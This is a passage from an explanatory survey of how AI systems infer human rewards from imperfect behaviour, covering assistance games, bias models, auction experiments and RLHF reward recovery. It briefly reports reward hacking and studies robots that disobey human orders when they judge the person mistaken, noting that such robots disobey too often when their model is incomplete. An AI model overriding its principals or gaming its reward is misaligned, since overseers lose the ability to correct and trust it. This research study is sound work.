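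This applies Boltzmann-rationality to the choice of a reward function. The programmer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the robot's training environment, but may not have considered other environments.

Suppose the designer trains a delivery robot in a town with no level crossings. Any weight the reward puts on crossings leads to the same behaviour there, so the written reward gives no evidence about how much crossings matter. The robot remains as uncertain about them as it was at the start, and a cautious robot will avoid them in a new town. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this approach reduced reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the written reward in ways its designer did not want. The robot can also ask the designer about the situations it is most unsure of.

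The method relies on the designer approximately solving the design problem in the training environment, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes. If the training town had crossings but the programmer failed to notice the long waits, the robot would take the omission as evidence that waiting doesn't matter.

### Assistance games

All of these learners stop observing before they act, whereas an assistance game lets the machine learn while it acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, defines an assistance game as one in which a person and a robot receive identical rewards. The reward depends on parameters θ that only the person knows. The robot does well only by serving the person's objective, so it has an incentive to learn what that objective is.

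For example, suppose a dispatch app assigns a 60 per cent probability to route A being better by 1 a day and a 40 per cent probability to route B being better by the same amount. It can choose the route itself or leave the choice to the courier, whom it models as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If the app chooses A every day, its expected loss is 0.4 a day, or 40 over 100 days. If it always leaves the choice to the courier, the expected loss is about 0.27 a day, or 27 in total. If it lets the courier choose for ten days and then uses those choices to pick the route itself, the expected loss falls to about 0.06 a day for the remaining 90 days, for a total of about 8.

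The person may also behave differently because the robot is learning. A courier who knows about the app might take A every morning for a week to show a preference for it, even when B is quicker. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) identifies the core of the problem as this tension between informing the assistant and getting a good result now.

Solving the game exactly is hard because the robot has to plan over its own future beliefs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this as too slow to do while the robot is operating, and gives a faster method for tasks in which one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards, and reports that most earlier experiments had around ten or fewer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives learning rules for repeated games. If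 the robot and the person each follow one of these rules, their average shortfall relative to about 63 per cent of the best achievable result is guaranteed to shrink to zero.

The robot in any such game still needs a behavioural model that gives the probability of each action under each θ. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses one in which the person's choices depend on a utility function plus random noise, and both players know the distribution of each. A dispatch app with this model would become steadily more confident that A is better while watching a courier who takes A because of a false radio report.

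### When the true reward is not on the list

Uncertainty protects the learner only if the true reward is among those it considers. A Bayesian learner that gives a reward zero probability will never raise that probability, whatever the expert does. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for a robot that can decide whether to follow orders.

They first show that a robot with a correct model, which acts on the average of the rewards it considers possible even when that means disobeying, does at least as well in expectation as one that always obeys, since it could always have chosen to obey. It does strictly better unless the person is perfectly rational. In the long run, its advantage is largest with people who make the most mistakes, though it also learns more slowly from them.

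They then gave simulated robots wrong models. The people were noisily rational, and each order was a choice among ten actions with ten features. A robot that fitted the most likely weights made the same choices even if it misjudged how noisy the person was, because that mistake only rescales the weights. If its model included irrelevant features as well as the right ones, it still did better than a robot that simply followed orders. But if its model lacked features that the person cared about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient robot.

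An app that considers only journey time shows why. Suppose the courier cares only about traffic lights, and the quicker route has fewer of them about half the time. The courier's choices then suggest that time hardly matters, so the app gives time a weight close to zero. However small that weight is, its sign makes the app always choose either the quickest route or the slowest. More data makes the estimate of the weight more certain, but the app still doesn't take lights into account.

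To deal with missing features, Milli and colleagues suggest including too many features rather than too few. They also suggest a test for missing ones. A robot that has all the relevant features can usually find weights that make any single order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys for an initial period and checks, for each order separately, whether it can find such weights. If there are no such weights for too many of the orders, it keeps obeying. With an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the original when features were missing, and no worse when they weren't.

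Suppose the app's three routes take 10, 15 and 20 minutes and the courier chooses the middle one. No weight on time makes that the best choice, which is evidence that the app's model is missing something. With only two routes, some weight on time explains either choice, so this test can never show that something is missing. The test also isn't designed to detect false beliefs. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not just noisily rational, and conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

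*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the objection, arguing that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. The paper accepts that such systems defer to correction better than systems with a fixed target. One could reply by extending the model to allow incomplete preferences, where a person neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good, but the robot would then have to infer more from the same choices.

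Widening the set of rewards also weakens the guarantee. Suppose both couriers believe the false radio report and B is really better by 0.5. The learner using the original range takes A 78 per cent of the time and loses 0.39 a day, nearly five times its supposed maximum. With correct limits on the couriers' losses, the range runs from −0.5 to 1. The minimax policy then takes A two days in three, and its regret can't exceed 0.33. This guarantee holds, but it is only slightly better than the 0.365 that the courier loses without help.

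## Simulated experts with a known reward and a known bias

The harm from a false assumption about an expert's errors depends on how the expert actually errs, which nobody can look up for a real expert such as a courier. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the courier's reward and bias, computes the behaviour they produce together, and runs an inference method on that behaviour. She can then compare the inferred reward with the one she chose, and repeat the test with slightly or completely wrong assumptions about the bias.

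In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain why they simulated people instead of recruiting them. An experimenter can't choose which bias a person has, and most people have several at once. She would also need to know what each person wants. If she asks, she has to assume that the biases she is studying don't affect the answers.

### Eight changes to one equation

The values of a perfectly rational expert satisfy the Bellman equation,

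V(s) = max over a of Σ τ(s′ | s, a)[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The value of a state is the reward that the best action brings now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, averaged over the possible next states. Chan and colleagues create eight kinds of imperfect expert by changing one part of this equation at a time:

| Part changed | Bias | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Boltzmann noise | Takes better actions more often, and expects to go on making mistakes |
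| Dynamics | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to a power n and rescales |
| Dynamics | Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value) and rescales |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Treats a gain of r as ln(1 + r), and a loss of r as −c ln(1 + r) |
| Present plus future | Extremal bias | Pursues the single best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Low discount factor | Gives too little weight to everything later |
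| Discounting | Short horizon | Plans h steps ahead and ignores the rest |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Divides R + V(s′) by 1 + kV(s′) |

Prospect bias is named after prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. Each bias has a number that sets its strength, which for optimism is ω. For example, suppose route A is equally likely to be clear (worth 1 to the courier) or jammed (worth 0). An optimistic courier with ω = 3.16 plans as though A were clear on 96 per cent of mornings.

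### Biased experts can reveal more

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Leaving any of three particular states earned a reward, and each reward could take four values, giving 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the expert's bias and its exact strength, watched 3, 15 or 30 steps, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each reward function.

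The measure of success was log loss, the average over many trials of −ln(the probability the observer gives to the true reward). A perfect score is 0, and an observer who ignores the behaviour and considers all 64 rewards equally likely scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

Every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the observer, given enough data, did better with the biased expert than with the perfectly rational one, which Chan and colleagues had expected to be the easiest to learn from. After 30 steps, the observer did best with the optimist at ω = 3.16, followed by the illusion of control at n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise at β = 10.

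The second of these is a misnomer, because an illusion of control requires n above 1. At n = 0.1, an expert facing odds of 90 to 10 thinks they are about 55 to 45, so it underestimates its control.

The comparison also favours the biased experts, because it uses each bias at its best setting. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. The experiment therefore shows that a bias can make behaviour more informative, but not that it usually does.

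The explanation lies in mutual information, which measures how much the policy reveals about the reward:

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π).

θ is the unknown reward, H(θ) is the observer's initial uncertainty about it, and H(θ | π) is the average uncertainty that remains once she knows the policy π. Behaviour is informative only if it differs between rewards, and an expert who maximises reward has no reason to make it differ.

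As before, the observer can learn from Boltzmann noise how much better one route is than the other. If A is better by 1, 2, 3 or 4, a rational courier takes A every day in all four cases, but a Boltzmann courier with β = 1 takes it on 73, 88, 95 or 98 per cent of days. Chan and colleagues prove that, for any number of possible rewards, there are cases where the rational expert's policy gives no information about the reward and the Boltzmann expert's policy determines it. The proof assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly, but she would need several hundred mornings to tell 95 per cent from 98.

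The prospect bias probably doesn't help because it changes only the reward, and the expert then maximises the changed reward just as strictly. The logarithm also brings large rewards closer together. Rewards of 1 and 4 become 0.69 and 1.61, so fewer of the expert's choices depend on which reward is larger.

### The merging car

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator. The simulated driver tries to move into the right-hand lane, where two cars are travelling at a speed of 0.8, while staying close to its preferred speed of 1.2. It plans three, five or seven steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. The only unknown part of its reward is the weight on speed, which has four possible values.

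The driver that looked seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever weight it gave to speed. The observer's log loss was 1.383, hardly better than the 1.386 from guessing. The drivers that looked five and three steps ahead also merged when the weight was low, but when it was high, they left the road to overtake the car in front. The log loss was 0.824 for the five-step driver and 0.690 for the three-step driver.

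The observer seems to have learnt only which of two groups the driver belonged to, because those two scores are almost exactly what that knowledge alone would produce. If one of the four weights leads to overtaking and three to merging, the average log loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.824. If two weights lead to each, it is ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

A second method, which returns one best estimate instead of probabilities, also did better with short-sighted drivers. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.999 for three steps, 0.940 for five and 0.350 for seven. But Chan and colleagues started this method's search at the true weights, so the test doesn't show that it could have found them from another starting point.

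A sensible driver merges in the same way whatever the weight is, so the extra information is useless on this road, but it can matter on another. The size of A's advantage matters in the same way to a courier whose roads change. For example, roadworks could later block A on half of all mornings, making it worse than B by 2 on each of those mornings. A would still be the better choice if its usual advantage is 3 or 4, but not if it is 1. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments a rational expert reveals nothing that would help after such a change, while a Boltzmann expert reveals everything.

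### Treating a bias as noise

These results assume that the observer knows the expert's bias. Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment in random environments with an observer who assumed that every expert was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. Her inferences became much worse, and in some cases they were worse than her starting beliefs. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases.

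A five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two rewards illustrates the problem. An expert who can plan only four steps ahead heads for the nearer reward because it doesn't see the other one. The observer assumes the expert considered both and concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

Log loss penalises such errors heavily. An observer who gives the true reward a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9, and an observer who gives it one in a million scores 13.8. A score worse than guessing therefore means the observer is confident of something false. The score does not measure how much reward a learner would lose by acting on the observer's conclusion, which could be little if the false reward leads to similar actions.

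In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias the expert had, but not its strength, did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. An observer who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another, assuming a low discount factor when the expert really had a short horizon, or the reverse, also did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise.

This looks more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorem that even a slightly wrong discount factor can ruin an inference. But their proof relies on a shaped reward that misleads the observer, and a list of 64 rewards, all zero in seven of the ten states, can include few, if any, shaped rewards.

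### Inferring the bias along with the reward

An observer who doesn't know the bias can treat it as one more unknown. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe an agent by its preferences, its beliefs, how noisy its choices are, how steeply it discounts the future, and whether it discounts hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter may be naive or sophisticated about its own future choices. They give each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range and calculate which combinations make the observed actions probable.

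Their examples take place in a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a donut shop just before she gets there. A rational agent who wanted donuts would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where Alice started. Under the model, either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is naive about temptation. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts when she came to the shop.

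Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop. She may be sophisticated and avoiding temptation. If the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The model allows both explanations, and each implies different preferences. The more firmly Beth believed that the noodle shop was open, the more she must like noodles for the second explanation to hold.

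In a third example, an agent eats donuts on two occasions and goes to the café once, by Beth's route. A model without time-inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. This probability depends partly on the researchers' prior and rises if that prior makes heavy noise less likely.

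Evans and colleagues did not generate these walks from known preferences, so they compared the model's conclusions with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people saw Alice or Beth choose the café twice, then rated four explanations of her walk. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 people who had not seen those café choices wrote their own explanations. The model and the people agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences as more likely than time-inconsistency.

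The third experiment asked 50 people about the agent with two donut visits. Evans and colleagues report that a majority, 54 per cent, thought the agent preferred the café, but their margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still suggests that people don't simply infer that an agent prefers whatever it chooses most often.

People could also share the model's mistakes, and Evans and colleagues name finding another standard as a priority for later work.

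### Learning how the expert plans

Evans and colleagues' observer can consider only the biases on her list. Shah and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do without a list by training a neural network to plan as the expert does. The network takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Its structure resembles applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, but training can change the details. To infer a reward, one holds the trained network fixed and adjusts the reward until the network's policy matches the expert's.

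Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning the planner and the reward together from nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the expert plans in the same way in similar environments, and add one of two further assumptions:

- The observer knows the expert's reward in some tasks. The network learns from 7,000 policies with known rewards, and then infers the rewards behind 1,000 others.
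- The expert is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and then adjusts itself and the rewards together to fit 8,000 of the expert's policies.

They tested both versions on random 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The experts were optimal, naive, sophisticated, myopic, or too confident or too doubtful that the likeliest outcome would happen, and each kind came with and without Boltzmann noise. The score is what a learner earns by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the most it could earn:

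| Method | Average of 12 experts | Optimal expert | Boltzmann expert | Naive expert with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the expert is optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
| Assume the expert is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Learn from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Start near optimal, then learn | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Learn without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
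| Exact planner in place of the network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

Both ways of learning beat both fixed assumptions on average. Without the optimal start or any known rewards, the method recovered almost nothing, as expected from the theorem.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support this only for experts without noise. The exact planner beat the networks by about ten points when the expert was optimal, but it failed so badly with some noisy experts that its average was well below the networks' average.

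They also measured how well each method predicted the expert's actions after the walls moved. For the optimal expert, the method that recovered 2.6 per cent of the reward predicted 72.4 per cent of actions correctly, more than any other method. The exact planner, which recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, predicted only 25.7 per cent correctly. Actions are hard to predict in these grids because several are often equally good. But an observer who chose a method by its predictive accuracy would have picked one that recovered almost none of the reward over one that recovered nearly all of it.

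### From behaviour straight to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) still assumes that some rewards are known but does not use a planner. Instead, it trains a network on pairs of behaviour and reward to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. On the grids of Shah and colleagues, the network scored close to the maximum for every kind of expert and never did worse than the earlier method. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that learning a planner and then inverting it was the bottleneck. Their result removes much of the earlier pessimism about learning a bias from data, provided that the observer has thousands of examples with known rewards.

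Another test of the method used a simulated robot arm. In one task, the expert was supposed to show a goal but drew circles around its mirror image on the other side of the table. Methods that assume a competent expert left the arm further from the goal than it had been at the start. The new method closed 93 per cent of the distance on average, compared with 96 per cent for a learner with the true reward. A consistent mirror image loses no information, because the network can learn to reverse it. The method did noticeably worse with experts who made many random movements, which do lose information.

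The training data covered 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the figure fell from 93 to 50 per cent. The guarantee also requires the experts to err in the same way during use as during training. A network that has learnt to reverse mirrored movements would presumably misread an expert who pointed straight at the goal.

### Options the expert never considered

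An expert may also choose well among the options it has noticed but miss a better one. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because he didn't see a larger, cheaper pack. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

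In the worst case, the observer infers the opposite of the true reward. Suppose the courier wants a short drive, knows two routes, A at 20 minutes and B at 35, and takes A. The observer doesn't know about B, but she knows two other routes that take 16 and 18 minutes, and assumes that the courier knows them too. To her, the courier has picked the slowest of three routes, so she infers a preference for long drives. If she adds B to her list, the average route takes about 22 minutes. A is faster than that, so the choice is now evidence that the courier prefers short drives, even though she still wrongly assumes that the courier knows the two faster routes.

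Freedman and colleagues tested learners that were wrong about which options the expert had, using four grids where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid lava. They generated 24 cases for each kind of mistake and measured the loss, meaning how much worse the learner did than if it had known the expert's real options. When the learner's list contained all of those options plus a better one, the average loss was 0.228. When it contained a better option but left out some of the expert's own, the average loss was 2.059 and the largest was 24.7. In the second group, the expert's choice could be the worst option on the learner's list.

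The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, so the high average comes from a few very large losses. Some mistakes even helped, by making the observer more confident in the correct reward. Freedman and colleagues prove that these gains and losses cancel on average if the expert makes the same choice from the real list as from the assumed one, and if the observer is equally likely to confuse the lists in either direction. The second condition seems unlikely to hold for real observers, who probably overestimate what other people have noticed more often than they underestimate it.

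Most of the lists in these experiments were random. In one more realistic case, the expert considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so overlooked a path that avoided the lava by not going to the goal. The learner lost 0.666 because of its one false assumption about which paths the expert considered. Freedman and colleagues suggest that an observer who is unsure should assume a long list, since she is then less likely to leave out the expert's options.

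### Fitting β

Learning a whole bias takes thousands of examples. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) test how well reward inference works when they fit only a single number, β. They first observe the expert in a few tasks with known rewards and find the β that makes its choices most probable. They then use this β to infer unknown rewards from a list of 1,000 candidates.

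When the simulated expert was Boltzmann-rational, 20 choices under known rewards were enough to fit a β that worked about as well as the true one. If the expert was very noisy, the fitted β worked much better than the usual default of β = 1.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose an observer considers only two possibilities, that A is better by 1 or that B is, and the first is true. A courier with β = 1 will take B on exactly two of three mornings about one time in six. The observer's odds that B is better are then exp(β) to 1, where β is the value the observer assumes. That gives B a probability of 52 per cent if the assumed β is 0.1, 73 per cent if it is 1, and 99.995 per cent if it is 10. The assumed β determines how quickly the observer becomes certain here because the list of rewards fixes the scale and the data are few, whereas earlier theorems treated a wrong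 β as a harmless change of scale.

Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated experts some of the biases that Chan and colleagues had defined, while the observer still assumed Boltzmann noise. Fitting β improved the inferred rewards for myopic and extremal experts but not for optimistic ones. Even where it helped, an observer who knew the real bias often did far better.

A fitted β may be unreliable if it changes from one known reward to the next or fits the expert's policy poorly. Neither sign appeared for extremely myopic experts (γ = 0.1), but an observer using the fitted β still did worse than one who knew the bias. Nearly every reward explained these experts equally well.

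The value of β also affects whether the observer should ask for demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration is a choice among all possible paths, so if the expert is reliable, it reveals more than a comparison between two paths. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons reveal more than demonstrations when β is low, because a noisy demonstrator often produces a path that gives little information about the reward.

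More recent work uses several values of β for the same person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assigns one to each feature of the reward, with high values for the features that the robot asked the demonstrator to attend to. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that when people rate language models' answers, β should depend on the answers as well as the question. Some questions tend to bias people's judgement, but a rater who avoids the bias still provides good evidence, which a low β for the whole question would discount.

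### What the experimenter puts in

Researchers can simulate only biases that they can write down. Most of these experiments also simulate one bias at a time, with only random noise added, whereas a real courier may be tired, misinformed and acting out of habit all at once. The network of Schwarzer and colleagues does not need a formula for the bias, but its tests used only experts generated from formulas. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption their method depends on.

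The true reward is also always among the candidates the observer considers. This was the case for Chan and colleagues' observer, which chose from 64 rewards, and for the observers of Ghosal and colleagues and of Freedman and colleagues. None of them could have discovered that an expert cared about something the candidates left out, the kind of omission that misled Milli and colleagues' robots.

These limits affect the encouraging results more than the discouraging ones. One simulated expert with a planted bias is enough to prove that treating a bias as noise can lead to the wrong reward. But to conclude that modelling a bias would help with real people, we also need to know that they have that bias or a similar one.

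Ghosal and colleagues also studied seven people, who were assigned rewards to pursue in a grid where slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and inferred the fifth. Fitting β improved the inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The participants' mistakes were real rather than simulated, but seven people are too few to show which biases fitting β handles well. The researchers also assumed that participants pursued the rewards they were assigned.

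## People and trained models whose goal is known from another source

People make mistakes that no researcher programmed, but a researcher can set their goal, for example by paying them according to a rule. For a trained AI model, the known goal is the reward its developers used in training. Comparing an inferred goal with the known one assumes that the person or model pursued the known goal.

### Bidding for money

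In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the amount they bid. A bidder's goal is described by a single number, the value of the object to that bidder. Economists routinely infer these values from bids in real auctions, where nobody can check the estimates. In *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, Bajari and Hortacsu (2003) tested several such methods on a laboratory experiment in which the values were recorded. Dyer, Kagel and Levin had run the experiment with 18 business students in Houston.

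In each auction, the experimenters gave every student a value drawn at random between $0 and $30. The winner received their value minus their bid in cash. Students submitted separate bids for an auction with three bidders and for one with six, and coin tosses decided which bids counted. Bajari and Hortacsu used 24 auctions from each of three sessions.

If bidders are rational and indifferent to risk, their bids alone reveal their values. Let G(b) be the share of bids below b, and g(b) the density of bids at b. With N bidders, someone with value v who bids b can expect a profit of

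(v − b) × G(b)^(N−1).

A slightly higher bid wins more often but earns less from each win. At the best bid these effects balance, which gives

v = b + G(b) / [(N − 1)g(b)].

An observer can estimate every term on the right-hand side of the equation from the bids. If bids are spread evenly from zero upwards, G(b)/g(b) equals b, so a bidder's value is 1.5 times the bid with three bidders and 1.2 times the bid with six.

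The students bid more than this theory predicts. With three bidders, they should have bid 67 per cent of their value, but they bid about 81 per cent on average. With six, they should have bid 83 per cent and bid about 87. Inferring their values by multiplying these bids by 1.5 and 1.2, as the theory implies, gives results roughly 22 per cent too high with three bidders and 4 per cent too high with six. Compared with the theoretical bid, overbidding reduced a student's expected profit by an average of only 36 cents per auction with three bidders and 5 cents with six. A deviation that loses the expert little can therefore cause a large error in the inferred goal.

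### Four explanations of the same bids

Bajari and Hortacsu compared four behavioural models. In the first, bidders are rational and indifferent to risk. In the second, bidders dislike risk and value a profit of x at x^θ, where θ is below 1. In the third, bidders learn by estimating their chance of winning from the bids they have seen so far. The fourth, called quantal response, adds Boltzmann noise to each bidder's choice and assumes that bidders allow for one another's noise. Bajari and Hortacsu also tried a version of the first model in which everyone knows that some people bid more aggressively than others.

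For each model, they compared the estimated distribution of values with the true one. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and true shares of values below each dollar amount, in percentage points:

| Behavioural model | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, all bidders alike | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Rational, bidders differ | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Rational and risk-averse | 1.6 | 1.8 |
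| Learning from earlier bids | 13.2 | 5.0 |
| Boltzmann noise | 11.8 | 10.5 |

The risk-averse model came closest in both cases, but this result depends heavily on a value of θ that did not come from the bids. Bajari and Hortacsu first tried to estimate each bidder's θ from the bids, but often got a negative number, which would mean that the students were bidding more than the object was worth to them. They then set θ to 0.5 for everyone, a figure that fits earlier experiments in which researchers knew the bidders' values. With θ = 0.5, the formula adds half as much to each bid, so the estimated values are about 1.25 times the bid with three bidders and 1.1 times with six. For typical bids, these estimates are 1.02 and 0.96 times the assigned value.

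For that reason, the 2003 working paper preferred the rational model with differing bidders, which needs no outside figure. The published version, *Are structural estimates of auction models reasonable?* (Bajari and Hortaçsu, 2005), instead concludes that the risk-aversion model gives reasonable estimates of bidders' values.

The failure of Boltzmann noise matters more for IRL, where such noise is the usual way to allow for mistakes. With six bidders, the Boltzmann model put the lowest value at $8.44, when it was really zero, even though Bajari and Hortacsu had built in the fact that the values were evenly spread. The estimate was wrong because a bidder with a low value almost never wins, so the choice of bid hardly affects the profit. If everyone else bids 87 per cent of their value, a student with a value of $5 who bids $8 can expect to lose less than one cent. A Boltzmann bidder would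 therefore bid $8 almost as often as $4. The students never bid more than their value, even when this mistake would have cost them almost nothing, and the Boltzmann model can't explain that.

The rational models' success with six bidders is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rational bidder with that many rivals bids close to the value. An observer could therefore estimate the values fairly well by multiplying every bid by 1.1.

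### Whether money was the goal

Bajari and Hortacsu also compared the estimates for individual students with their assigned values, using the model in which bidders differ. Most estimates were within about ten per cent of the assigned values. One student's estimates were about 20 per cent too high with both three and six bidders.

Bajari and Hortacsu suggest that some students may have got a thrill from winning. If winning was worth an extra 20 per cent to this student, the estimate is correct, and the assigned value leaves out part of what the student wanted. If the student was inattentive or bad at auctions, the assigned value is correct instead. Bajari and Hortacsu acknowledge that the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Distinguishing them would require other evidence, such as the student's behaviour in a game where winning brings a thrill but no money.

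Risk aversion may also be the wrong explanation, even though it gave the best values. Bajari and Hortacsu used the assigned values to calculate how risk-averse each student would have to be to make the observed bids, on a scale where 0 means indifference to risk and higher numbers mean a stronger dislike of it. One student would have to dislike risk with three bidders (0.53) and enjoy it with six (−0.18). Many of the others also seemed much less risk-averse with six. The student, the value and the payment were the same in both cases, so a fixed attitude to risk of this kind cannot explain both bids. An observer who assumed a fixed attitude would have inferred roughly the right rewards from a false account of why people overbid.

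### The same people in two auctions

Bajari and Hortacsu could not infer both risk attitudes and values from the bids in their data. Chernomaz and Yoshimoto (2014), in *Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?*, used a later experiment that provided more information. In each round, three undergraduates received values between $0 and $18.75 and bid against one another. Two of them then teamed up and shared the higher of their two values, while the third kept the same value but faced stronger competition.

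Most of the values stayed the same while the competition changed, so differences in the bids gave information about the bidders' attitudes to risk. Comparing the bids in this way is similar to observing an expert in two environments.

Chernomaz and Yoshimoto found that a model without risk aversion again overestimated bidders' values, and that allowing for risk aversion improved the estimates considerably. The most accurate version estimated the exact form of bidders' attitudes to risk from the data, within limits taken from economic theory, instead of fixing it in advance. For their better models, a statistical test found no significant difference between the estimated and true distributions of values. They take this as strong support for such estimates. The result is reassuring, but the test may have missed a difference because their sample was fairly small.

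### A game that seemed slower than it was

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study experts who are wrong about what their actions do. They model the expert as a maximum-entropy planner with a false model of the dynamics. They first observe the expert pursuing several known goals and find the dynamics that make its actions most probable. They then keep those dynamics fixed and infer an unknown goal.

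In the courier's case, this would mean paying them for a few weeks to reach certain addresses as early as possible. The observer could infer from the routes what the courier believes about the traffic, and then use those beliefs to interpret the courier's routes on ordinary mornings.

One known goal is not enough to identify the courier's beliefs. If the courier only drives to the office, the observer can explain any route by supposing the courier believes every road leads straight there. That explanation fails once the courier drives to several addresses, because one set of beliefs has to account for all the routes. Reddy and colleagues also suggest limiting the beliefs to outcomes that some action could really produce.

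Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only on simulated users, who moved around a seven-by-seven grid with scrambled controls. A user might press "left" and go down without realising that the buttons had been scrambled. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could not recover the reward when it assumed the user understood the controls. It recovered the reward accurately when it used beliefs about the controls that had been inferred first. Estimating the beliefs and the reward at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than this two-step method. Reddy and colleagues connect the result to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since here too the observer has to separate a reward from an unknown way of pursuing it.

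They then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander. The players knew which of nine possible landing sites to aim for. They often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, much as the ten players in Hong and colleagues' later study did. The researchers tried 100 random settings of the game's physics to find those under which the players' actions would have been closest to optimal. Game speed mattered most, and the best fit was a game slower than the real one.

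Reddy and colleagues used this result to build an assistant. Whenever a player pressed a button, the assistant calculated where the craft would have gone in the slower game, then fired whichever engine would take it there in the real one. Players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. On average, they rated their agreement that the craft did what they intended at 5.25 out of 7 with the assistant and 2.75 without it.

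The improvement shows that the inferred physics was useful, but not that the players believed in it. Someone who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly would also play as though it ran more slowly, and the same assistant would help. The craft flew 30 per cent more slowly with the assistant, which presumably makes the game easier for anybody with slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows a human player's true beliefs. The researchers chose the landing sites, so the experiment with people tested the inference of beliefs, not goals.

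The researchers also found that the physics fitted to each player was the same as the physics fitted to the earlier players combined. The players seem to have shared the same flaw in their flying, so averaging over more of them would not have removed it.

### Recovering a language model's training reward

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A separate reward model, which stands in for human judgement, scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can keep the reward model and compare it with the reward an observer infers from the answers. Language models trained this way learn their behaviour, unlike the scripted experts in Kim and colleagues' arithmetic test.

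In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. The researchers then looked for a weighted sum of features from the language model's internal representation of the text that would give non-toxic text from the trained model a higher reward than toxic text from the original one. The inferred rewards correctly classified 84.15 per cent of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model, and 88.52 per cent for the larger.

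These figures measure agreement with a dataset's toxicity labels, not with the training reward. Joselowitz and colleagues report that both inferred rewards matched the labels slightly better than the training reward did. The inferred rewards must therefore have disagreed with the training reward about some sentences, so they did not recover it exactly.

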